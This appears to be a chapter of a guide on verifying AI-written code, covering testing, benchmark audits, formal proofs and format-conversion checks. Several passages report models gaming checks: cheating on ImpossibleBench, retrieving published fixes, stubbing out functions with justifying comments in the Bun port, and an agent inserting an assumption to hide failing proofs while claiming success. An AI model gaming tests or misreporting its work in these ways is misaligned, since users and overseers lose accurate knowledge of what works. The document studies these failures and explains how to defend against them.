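The first `assert` requires every range to run forwards, and the second requires each range to end before the next begins. The last checks that the input and output cover the same days. This avoids the oracle problem because nobody has to work out the right answer for any particular input. Every part of the rule is necessary, since a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first two lines, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the last.

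Whether random inputs find the bug depends on how the test draws them. Suppose each input has two date ranges, and the test makes each range by picking two days at random out of N and putting them in order. The chance that one range ends on the day the other begins is about 4/(3N). If the days come from a whole year, that chance is 0.37 per cent, and 300 random tests have about a one in three chance of missing the bug. If they come from only ten days, it is 13 per cent, and 30 tests have less than a 2 per cent chance of missing the bug. Many bugs appear only when values coincide like this, so drawing from a small set of values makes random tests more likely to find them.

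The statistical *rule of three* estimates how high a program's failure rate could be after it passes every test. If a program fails on a share q of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent random tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If a test fails and the model repairs the program, the count of passed tests starts again from zero.

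The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the tests. The faulty function satisfies it for random dates in a year, because its failure rate of 0.37 per cent is below 1 per cent. But holiday bookings often run back to back, with one guest leaving on the day the next arrives, so the function could fail on most of the flat's real calendars. Including a sample of real inputs in the tests helps catch such failures, though only a proof covers every possible input.

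Differential testing is another way to get expected results. It compares the program with a *reference program* that does the same job, which can be slow as long as it is simple. For the date ranges, the reference could mark each occupied day on a calendar and then list the unbroken runs. Comparing it with the corrected function, the one with `<=`, reveals a new disagreement. Given 1–5 and 6–9, the function returns two ranges and the calendar program returns one, 1–9. Both answers are sorted and disjoint, and they cover the same days. The owner never said whether neighbouring ranges should be joined, so neither program is wrong until somebody decides. Differential testing is good at finding such gaps in a specification, but it can't find a mistake that both programs share, which is a serious risk if the same model wrote both.

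*Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and checks for crashes, endless loops and memory errors. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part of the code and varies it further. It would quickly find that `merge` can crash when a booking has no end date. It would never report the bug with touching ranges, because the function returns normally and the fuzzer has no correct result to compare the output against.

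*Mutation testing* checks the tests rather than the program. A tool makes one small change to a program that is thought to be correct, runs the tests, and records whether any of them fails. If the tool replaces `max(merged[-1][1], end)` with `end` in the corrected function, the owner's third test fails because the result becomes 1–4. If it replaces `<=` with `<`, all three tests still pass, which shows that none of them covers touching ranges. Some changes that pass every test are harmless. For example, sorting the ranges by starting day alone never affects the final result, so no test could detect it. The method is slow on large projects because every change requires running all the tests again.

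### How often tests give the wrong verdict

In 2023, the EvalPlus project built HumanEval+, the larger test set in the study by Stroebl and colleagues, by expanding HumanEval to about 80 times as many tests. It used correct solutions to generate the expected results. Many model-written programs that had passed the original tests failed the expanded set, which showed how many errors a small set of tests can miss.

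Extra tests are harder to get for real software. SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard benchmark for fixing such software, has 500 tasks taken from problems that people reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

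METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared such passes with the judgement of people who maintain the software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the projects review 296 model-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68 per cent of those, so their verdicts were far from consistent. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the model-written patches that passed the tests.

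Maintainers refused some patches over style or the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem. Only the last two kinds of refusal may matter for a private script, so it would be a misreading to say that half of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that both passed the tests and satisfied the maintainers hardly changed, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them and being refused only for code quality.

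The models were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as a human contributor would. But METR also made the comparison more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

Tests also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required specific implementation details. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that used any other name failed before any test ran. In another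 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, which is 16 per cent of the 500 and already more than the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Three experts had reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove exactly these flaws, which suggests that checking tests by reading them can miss many.

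METR's maintainers, by contrast, reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. The two results are compatible because even if a test would reject some correct programs, the programs it actually rejects may be faulty.

OpenAI first recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a separate audit of the full set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than OpenAI's "broken",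 which also covers tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least ten percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of those passes. Models may also have seen the expected solutions in training. The audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests this, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

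A user can check a test suite for both kinds of error before relying on it. A new test should fail on the unmodified program and pass on a correct solution. Ideally, the user tries it on two correct solutions written in different ways, because a test that accepts one and rejects the other is probably checking something the user never asked for. The user should also include in the request any name or format that the tests depend on.

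### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model can also *game the checker* by producing an output that passes without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this with coding tasks altered to be impossible to pass without cheating. The leading models of the time cheated often, and stronger ones generally cheated more. These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary work, where a model usually has an honest way to pass. But a badly written test can make an ordinary task impossible by accident, and users often don't know whether what they've requested is possible.

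Cheating has since become common enough to distort measurements of models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

Looking up the answer is a milder form of the problem. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, examined successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro by Opus 4.8 Max, a version of Claude. In 63 per cent of them, the model had found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to both, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had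 already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from project histories.

In Cursor's figures, retrieved fixes account for 63 per cent of the 87.1 score, or about 55 points, but closing off the sources lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could therefore apparently have solved about three-quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix without looking anything up. A retrieved fix is still a real fix, and someone who wants working software may be glad of it. But retrieval makes the score a worse forecast of performance on new problems, which have no published answer to find.

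To guard against false passes, users should prevent the model from changing the tests that decide whether its code passes, and should hide some of those tests from it. When measuring ability, they should also block the model's access to the project's later history and the web. They can also tell the model that "this can't be done" is an acceptable result, so that it has an honest alternative.

*ImpossibleBench* suggests also planting a test that contradicts the written request. If the program passes that test, the model has followed the test against the user's wishes. The user has to state clearly that the written request takes priority over the tests, because otherwise a model that follows the planted test has done nothing wrong.

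### The Bun port

Running tests is an unusually good way to check a *port*, a translation of a program into another programming language. Users should notice no difference between the two programs, so the old one can supply the right answer for any input.

Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript applications. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig until May 2026, when its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been making Bun crash. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took 11 days from the first step to merging into Bun's main code. The model usage would have cost around $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his account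 is not independent.

The tests were in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same suite could run against both versions. On Debian Linux, it had 60,624 tests that made 1,386,826 comparisons. Before the merge, the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted a test and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

Earlier, weaker checks had been easy to satisfy. When the goal was only to make the code compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify them. Sumner was already using separate copies of the model as reviewers, which saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. He now told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The later tests would also have caught any empty function they called.

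The suite also wrongly rejected an improvement. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and passed only if Bun reported an error. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in the two languages but behaved differently. Zig's `assert` always runs the expression inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` drops the expression from release builds, which are what users install. One such expression also updated a list of files, so a feature that reloads web pages after an edit worked in Bun's debug builds but broke in some cases for users. Tests can catch this kind of bug only if they run on release builds.

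Other bugs needed inputs that the suite evidently lacked. UTF-16 encodes text in two-byte units. The old version ignored a stray last byte, but the new one crashed on it. Comparing the two versions on files cut off at random points would probably have exposed the difference. The port also contained a placeholder that nobody had replaced, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which could also trigger an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

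The checking continued after the merge. Sumner's team set up fuzzers for every part of Bun that reads a file format. By July these had run 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The next release, 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues by Bun's own count, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists another 166 on 10 October. These totals cover the whole project, so they don't show how many mistakes came from porting. The figure of 19 is a minimum because it dates from before the stable release.

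Prisma, an outside user, ran the Rust version in its cloud service and found that it behaved better there than the stable release it had been testing. The company added that the `unsafe` code, where Rust's compiler relaxes some memory checks, still needed auditing. By Sumner's count, about 4 per cent of the Rust code was in `unsafe` blocks.

Tero Piirainen, a developer who builds on Bun, was much more critical in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, written days before the release. He pointed to weeks of missed release dates and more than 5,000 open proposals for changes, and doubted that code with so many `unsafe` blocks had delivered the promised memory safety. He would have preferred Zig code that people understood. The test suite can't settle that disagreement, because its tests check only what Bun does, not whether people can still maintain it.

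## Proving that code meets its specification

The three tests for the date-merging function missed its bug because none of them used touching ranges. A proof avoids such gaps by treating the input as an unknown, just as school algebra shows that (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 for every x without trying any numbers. A proof that the function is right for an arbitrary list of ranges covers touching ones too, even if nobody thought of them. But the user first has to define "right" in a formal language.

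### One function, from code to proof

The Dafny language comes with a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that the code meets the specification written beside it. Verus is a similar verifier for Rust. This Dafny function, adapted from a Verus example by Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, should find the largest number in a list:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
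  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a *precondition*, which must be true whenever other code calls the function. Here it means the list is not empty. The `ensures` line is the *postcondition*, which means no number in the list is greater than m when the function returns. The `invariant` lines are *loop invariants*, which hold before the loop starts and after every pass. They mean that i stays within the list and that m is at least as large as each of the first i numbers.

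A verifier can't follow the loop pass by pass, because the list could have any length. It uses the invariants to break the claim into a few logical conditions:

1. At the start, i is 0. No numbers come before position 0, so the invariants hold.
2. If the invariants hold before a pass, they hold after it. Let m′ be the larger of m and a[i]. Each of the first i + 1 numbers must be at most m′.
3. The loop stops when i equals the length of the list. The invariant about m then covers the whole list, which gives the postcondition.
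4. The loop does stop, because the length minus i falls by one on each pass and never goes below 0.

Dafny translates the program into a simpler language called Boogie. The Boogie tool derives the conditions and passes them to Z3 (Gauci, 2014, *Dafny*). Z3 is an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical formulas true. The verifier uses it to search for a counterexample to each condition. A counterexample to the second condition would be a position k ≤ i with a[k] > m′. If k is less than i, the invariant gives a[k] ≤ m ≤ m′. Otherwise k equals i, and a[i] ≤ m′ by the definition of m′. Both cases contradict a[k] > m′, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the condition holds for every list. The query that Verus generates for this condition is about 6,000 lines long, according to Shah and colleagues, because it includes many standard facts about lists and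 other basic types.

Dafny accepts this function, but the function doesn't always return the largest number. Given −3 and −1, it returns 0. No number in the list is greater than 0, so the postcondition holds, but 0 isn't in the list. The user needs a second postcondition, `ensures m in a`. Dafny then rejects the function until somebody changes the starting value of m from 0 to a[0] and adds `m in a` as an invariant. The precondition now matters because an empty list has no a[0].

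The solver may also fail to prove a true condition, which is a false rejection. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), Claude Code verified implementations of more than thirty published algorithms. Whole programs there could fail verification even when each condition passed on its own, so the final check should cover the entire program.

### What a solver's verdict rests on

Dafny and Verus, unlike Lean, normally produce no proof term for a small kernel to check, so the user has to trust the solver's answer and the translation that produced its query. The Z3 solver alone has 519,367 lines of code by Shah and colleagues' count. People have found dozens of soundness bugs in it, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports another case where it wrongly answered "unsatisfiable".

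Leonardo de Moura helped write Z3 before he created Lean. In his March 2026 slides, *Lean*, he listed what he saw as Lean's advantages: programs and proofs share one language with no translation layer, the trusted kernel is small, and other people can check exported proofs independently. A solver-based tool, by contrast, has a very large trusted base. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that nobody can re-check a Verus pass outside Verus. They work for Asymptotic, which makes a competing tool.

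Bryan Parno, one of the creators of Verus, built the solver Sundance with Shah and colleagues. It has 13,612 lines of code and produces a separately checkable proof with every "unsatisfiable" result. On Verus queries that they had not used during development, Sundance solved 90.2 per cent within a minute, compared with 97.7 per cent for Z3 with proof generation switched on.

Philipp extended Z3 to write certificates and had AI agents build verified checkers for them. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages, though the packages were his own examples and the checkers themselves. His method also checks the last step of the translation. Users still have to trust the Rust compiler, the earlier translation steps and the people who reviewed the specifications.

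Lean's advantage is also smaller than the list suggests. Its kernel had soundness bugs in 2026 too, and "no translation layer" applies only to programs written in Lean. Asymptotic's tool has to translate Rust into Lean first, and the company checked the translation by running both versions on 19,555 test cases. Solver-based tools also do more of the proving automatically. In slides published in June, Lean's developers (2026) concede that generating verification conditions inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far".

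Solver bugs are unlikely to affect an honest user. *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics* (2025) ran Boogie on systematically generated programs and found no incorrect program that Boogie accepted. Triggering Z3's known bugs generally takes specially constructed formulas.

A much easier way to get a false pass is to add an assumption. The line `assume(false)` tells Verus to treat a falsehood as true, which lets it prove anything after that line. Philipp cites a report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress failing conditions and still announced success. The attribute `external_body`, described in Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components*, makes the verifier accept a function's stated behaviour without checking its code. Before relying on a pass, a user should search the code for `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`, and confirm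 that the specification is still the one they approved.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

The next function has a postcondition that sounds like a definition of sorting, since it requires the output to be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |b| ==> b[j] <= b[k]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The missing requirement is that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Some obvious ways of writing this are still too weak, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

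| Postcondition | A wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | The empty list |
| In order, with the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same set of values | 1, 3 |
| In order, with the same length and the same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, with each value as many times as in the input | None |

In Dafny the last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset is a collection that ignores order but counts repeats.

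Some published specifications have the same fault. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) show one for a function that should sort a list and remove duplicates, but returning the empty list satisfies it. They found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, some because models lost requirements while translating them and others because people had written them incompletely. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify that two numbers share no factor above 1, but it required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

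A precondition can also be too narrow. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model-written specification for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter. The specification covered only lower-case input and allowed any capital letter as output, so turning "b" into "Q" would satisfy it. The verifier accepted this specification, and also accepted the postcondition `true`, which every output satisfies.

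Even a program with no postcondition can be called "verified". Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 follow a published method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the outputs, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, because the example in the method's prompt had none. Dafny still checked that the programs would finish and wouldn't read past the end of a list, but not that they returned the right answer.

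One system required every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8 per cent on another. Faulty tests or translation errors may explain some of these failures, but the most likely cause is a specification that left out part of the task. A sound verifier can therefore have a substantial false acceptance rate when judged by whether the program does what the user wanted.

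Before anyone writes a proof, a user can test the specification by checking that its postcondition accepts correct outputs and rejects deliberately wrong ones. Trying the empty list as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3 exposes the faulty specification in seconds. Reading the specification, or using claimcheck to translate it back into English, may catch requirements that no example covers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a model's bad proof at worst wastes time, because the checker rejects it, but the checker doesn't protect against a bad specification. It therefore advises special care when a model writes both.

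### Benchmarks of verified code

The largest benchmark, by Bursuc and colleagues, is from September 2025. It tests what they call *vericoding*, in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and the experiments used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. Off-the-shelf models usually had five attempts and saw the error messages from earlier ones. They succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

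More than 60 per cent of the Lean tasks came from a source with no Dafny or Verus versions. Because the models were solving different problems, these figures don't show that Lean proofs are three times as hard to write.

Verina and Clever, two smaller Lean benchmarks from 2025, have 189 and 161 tasks and also require models to write specifications. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) covers five Lean benchmarks, including Verina and Clever, and reports solve rates of up to 100 per cent on two of the five.

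*VeriContest* (2026) scores each stage of the work separately, on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with Verus. In May 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, had these results:

| Task | Solved |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 97.51% |
| Write the specification | 57.16% |
| Write the proof, given the program and specification | 13.82% |
| Write all three from a description in English | 6.76% |

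By October, proofs no longer looked like the main obstacle. Serbanuta and colleagues restated the specifications of the 1,007 problems then in the collection as 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved them all. Opus 5.5 had up to 40 official checks per theorem, whereas GPT-5.5 had been given only one attempt, but 71 per cent of Opus 5.5's proofs passed the first check. The company also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. The model solved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The known Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them.

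All of these proofs depend on the restated specifications. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of them. Of the remaining 349, the company reviewed only 40, sampled from a group of 178, and found no faults in those 40.

No comparable improvement has appeared on the full task. Vempaty and colleagues' system, which used the older Claude Opus 4.7, produced a verified program that passed the tests in 7.79 per cent of its attempts on the benchmark's LeetCode problems. Proving that code meets a given specification has become much easier for problems of this size, but there is far less evidence that models can write the right specification.

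### lean-zip, a verified compression library

Competition problems are short, while lean-zip is a larger project in which AI agents used Lean to write and verify a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, ran the project. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 accepted sets of changes between 19 February and 22 April 2026.

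One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and then decompressing it returns the original data. De Moura summarised the result in slides as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input", which leaves out the size limit. The theorem also has a gap much like the one in the sorting example, because two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. Showing that the output is smaller, and that other programs can read it, takes further theorems or tests. De Moura reports that the library passed its test suite before the agents proved it correct.

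*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April test in which Claude was asked to find faults in a verified library. The theorems and documentation had been removed so that Claude would not know the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with more than 105 million executions in total. It found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find two faults that the proofs did not cover.

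One flaw was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so for the largest possible request, 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total wrapped round to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the flaw, which affected every version of Lean up to that time.

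The other fault was in the code that lean-zip uses to open ZIP archives, which had no theorems proved about it. The code accepted the size listed for an archive's contents without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The proofs only partly explain the impressive absence of memory errors in the rest of the code, since Lean's type system prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs. The fuzzing also checked only for crashes and memory errors, so it barely tested the main theorem.

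Proofs commonly leave out the kinds of problem that lean-zip had, and several others. Dafny proves that a loop ends but not how soon, so a verified sorting function may still be too slow to use. An ordinary postcondition doesn't limit memory use either. The proof is about the source code, but the user runs the compiled program, and *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, 2025) notes that both Dafny's verifier and its compiler have had soundness bugs. The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known software proofs. Its developers point out in *What the Proofs Assume* that a proof can't guarantee anything about the physical world, such as the effects of cosmic rays on a chip.

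If a program calls a payment service, a proof that the program is correct depends on assumptions about how the service behaves. The proof also covers only the requirements written in the specification. For example, a password checker can be proven to give the right answer every time and still reveal, by how long it takes, how many characters of a guess were correct.

### When a proof is worth the cost

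Before language models, few projects had the time and people for proofs on this scale. The seL4 kernel project took about 20 person-years and produced more than 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code, according to *PROMISE* (2026).

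Models have made small proofs cheap. In Serbanuta and colleagues' main run, the median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes, and the whole benchmark cost $1,792. A second run tried the cheaper GPT-6 Luna first and used Opus 5.5 only where Luna failed. This run cost about $643, although some usage wasn't recorded.

Cost estimates for verifying large programs vary widely. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) puts the cost of proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with an AI agent at $0.9 million to $1.8 million, based on $12.60 per goal. At $1.35 per goal, the average cost of the competition proofs, the total would be about $95,000 to $189,000. The lower estimate is probably too optimistic, because *PROMISE* reports that models do much worse on large proofs whose parts depend on one another. But even $1.8 million is less than the cost of 20 person-years at $100,000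 each.

With proofs this cheap, most of the cost of verifying a small program is in writing and reviewing the specification. Suppose that this takes an hour of a programmer's time at $60, and that testing alone leaves a 2 per cent chance of a serious bug. Even if the proof removed that risk entirely, it would pay for itself only if the bug would cost more than about $3,000. Proof is therefore not worthwhile for most private scripts, but it is for many programs that handle payments, encryption keys or medical doses. It is also worthwhile for code that reads files from strangers, because an attacker can look for an input that no test covered.

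The specification should also be much easier to review than the program. The simplest specification of seL4 has about 3,000 lines, less than a third as many as the C code. Sorting is an extreme case, since two lines can specify it however complicated the algorithm is. For a web page or a report, a complete specification may be as long as the code and just as likely to be wrong, so running tests and looking at the result is a better use of time.

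Few programs need a proof of every part. In lean-zip, the compression code is well suited to proof because it has a short specification and very many possible inputs. The archive reader needed at least a theorem or a test requiring it to reject a file whose declared size is larger than the data it holds.

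## Checking format conversions

One of lean-zip's theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A user can test for a similar property, though not prove it, when a language model converts a ledger, a recipe or an address book from one format to another. Conversions should be easy to check because the user already has the right content and wants to change only its form. How much of the checking a program can do depends on whether the result should keep everything in the source.

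### Lossless conversion, lossy conversion and extraction

A *lossless* conversion, such as turning a CSV table into JSON, keeps everything, so the user could rebuild the source from the result. CSV is plain text with commas between values and usually one record per line, while JSON labels every value with its field name. A program can compare the two files value by value if it accounts for how each format represents dates, numbers and text.

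A *lossy* conversion drops some information on purpose. For example, saving a spreadsheet as CSV keeps the results of the formulas but not the formulas. An exact comparison with the source would reject even a correct result, so the user first has to specify what may be lost, preferably as code. If amounts should become whole pounds, a program can round the source amounts and then check that the output matches them exactly.

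When a conversion rounds amounts to the nearest pound, checking that the totals agree within a tolerance is much weaker than checking that they match exactly. Rounding moves each amount by up to 50p, so the total of 1,000 amounts could move by up to £500. But rounding errors mostly cancel, and if the pence are evenly spread, the total will usually move by less than £20. A tolerance of £500 would therefore accept a difference of £400, which is almost certainly a mistake.

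*Extraction* turns prose into fields, such as the supplier, date and amount in an email. The source has no fields to compare with, and somebody has to decide that "the usual forty-two fifty" means £42.50. If the model must quote the passage behind each value, a program can confirm that the passage is in the source. But *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) points out that a quotation can be genuine and still not support the answer. A person therefore has to read the quotation, which takes less time than reading the whole email. Checking only the quoted passages won't reveal values that the model overlooked.

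### Five checks on a ledger

Suppose a bookkeeper has a ledger of 1,000 entries in CSV and asks a model to convert it to JSON. The dates put the day first, and every account number has five digits. One entry and its correct conversion look like this:

```
0417,03/04/2026,00731,125.50

{"entry": "0417", "date": "2026-04-03",
 "account": "00731", "amount": "125.50"}
```

The bookkeeper can run five checks, starting with the cheapest:

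1. Parse the output, which means reading it with an ordinary JSON program.
2. Validate it against a schema.
3. Compare the number of records and the total of the amounts with the source.
4. Compare every record with the source after normalising both.
5. Convert the result back to CSV and compare it with the original file.

Parsing catches missing brackets and output that breaks off halfway. It can miss a field that appears twice in one record, because many JSON parsers silently keep only the last value.

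A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the fields and types that a file must have. This one describes a single entry:

```
{"type": "object",
 "required": ["entry", "date", "account", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false,
 "properties": {
   "entry":   {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
   "date":    {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
   "account": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$"},
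   "amount":  {"type": "string", "pattern": "^-?[0-9]+[.][0-9]{2}$"}}}
```

All four fields must be present, with no others. An account must be text with exactly five digits. The amount is also text, because many programs store JSON numbers in a binary form that can't represent 0.10 exactly. Some validators ignore `format` unless the user switches it on, so it's worth testing the schema first on an impossible date such as 31 February.

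The next two checks take a few lines of Python, assuming that standard library functions have already read the files into `csv_rows` and `json_rows`:

```
def from_csv(r):
    date = datetime.strptime(r["date"], "%d/%m/%Y")
    return (r["entry"], date.strftime("%Y-%m-%d"),
            r["account"], Decimal(r["amount"]))

def from_json(r):
    return (r["entry"], r["date"], r["account"], Decimal(r["amount"]))

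source = [from_csv(r) for r in csv_rows]
output = [from_json(r) for r in json_rows]

assert len(output) == len(source)
assert sum(r[3] for r in output) == sum(r[3] for r in source)
assert sorted(output) == sorted(source)
```

The three `assert` lines compare the counts, the totals and the records. The count should come from a CSV reader, as here, not from the number of lines, because a quoted value can contain a line break. The two functions *normalise* the records by writing equal values in the same way, so 125.5 and 125.50 count as the same amount. Sorting the records makes the last comparison ignore their order but still count repeats, like the multiset in the specification of sorting. If the order matters, the user should leave out `sorted`.

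The last check is a *round trip*, in which a model or a program converts the result back to the original format.

Now suppose the model makes one of four mistakes. It leaves out an entry, swaps the amounts of two entries, writes account 00731 as 731, or reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March. The output parses in every case, and the other checks give these results:

| Mistake | Schema | Count | Total | Record comparison | Round trip by the same model | Round trip by code |
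|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped row | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Swapped amounts | missed | missed | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Lost zeros | caught | missed | missed | caught | may be missed | caught |
| Day and month exchanged | missed | missed | missed | caught | missed | caught |

Swapping two amounts leaves the total unchanged, but separate totals for each account would reveal the swap if the entries belonged to different accounts.

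The schema catches the lost zeros because it requires five digits. Without that requirement, the record comparison would still catch the mistake, but only because it treats account numbers as text. If it converted them to numbers, 00731 and 731 would be equal. Every normalising rule hides some differences, so it's best to start with an exact comparison and add a rule only when a harmless difference makes it fail.

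The swapped day and month are the hardest mistake to find, because the wrong date, 2026-03-04, is a real date in the right format. When the same model converts the file back, it may again put the month first and write 03/04/2026, which matches the source. A program that always writes the day first would return 04/03/2026, which doesn't match the source.

If the model swapped the day and month in every entry, the schema check would soon fail, because 13 April would become the 4th day of month 13. But a model can swap them only where the result is a valid date. Swapping gives a different valid date for 132 days of the year, so if the ledger's 1,000 entries are spread evenly over the year, about 360 could have wrong dates that the schema accepts.

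The record comparison catches all four mistakes, but it depends on the bookkeeper's reading of the source. The checks that take less work are still useful because they show what kind of mistake to look for, and some work when nobody can match the records one by one.

### Asking for a program instead of the data

The function `from_csv` already does most of the conversion. For a regular file like this ledger, the user should therefore ask the model for a converter program, then test and run it, instead of asking for the converted data.

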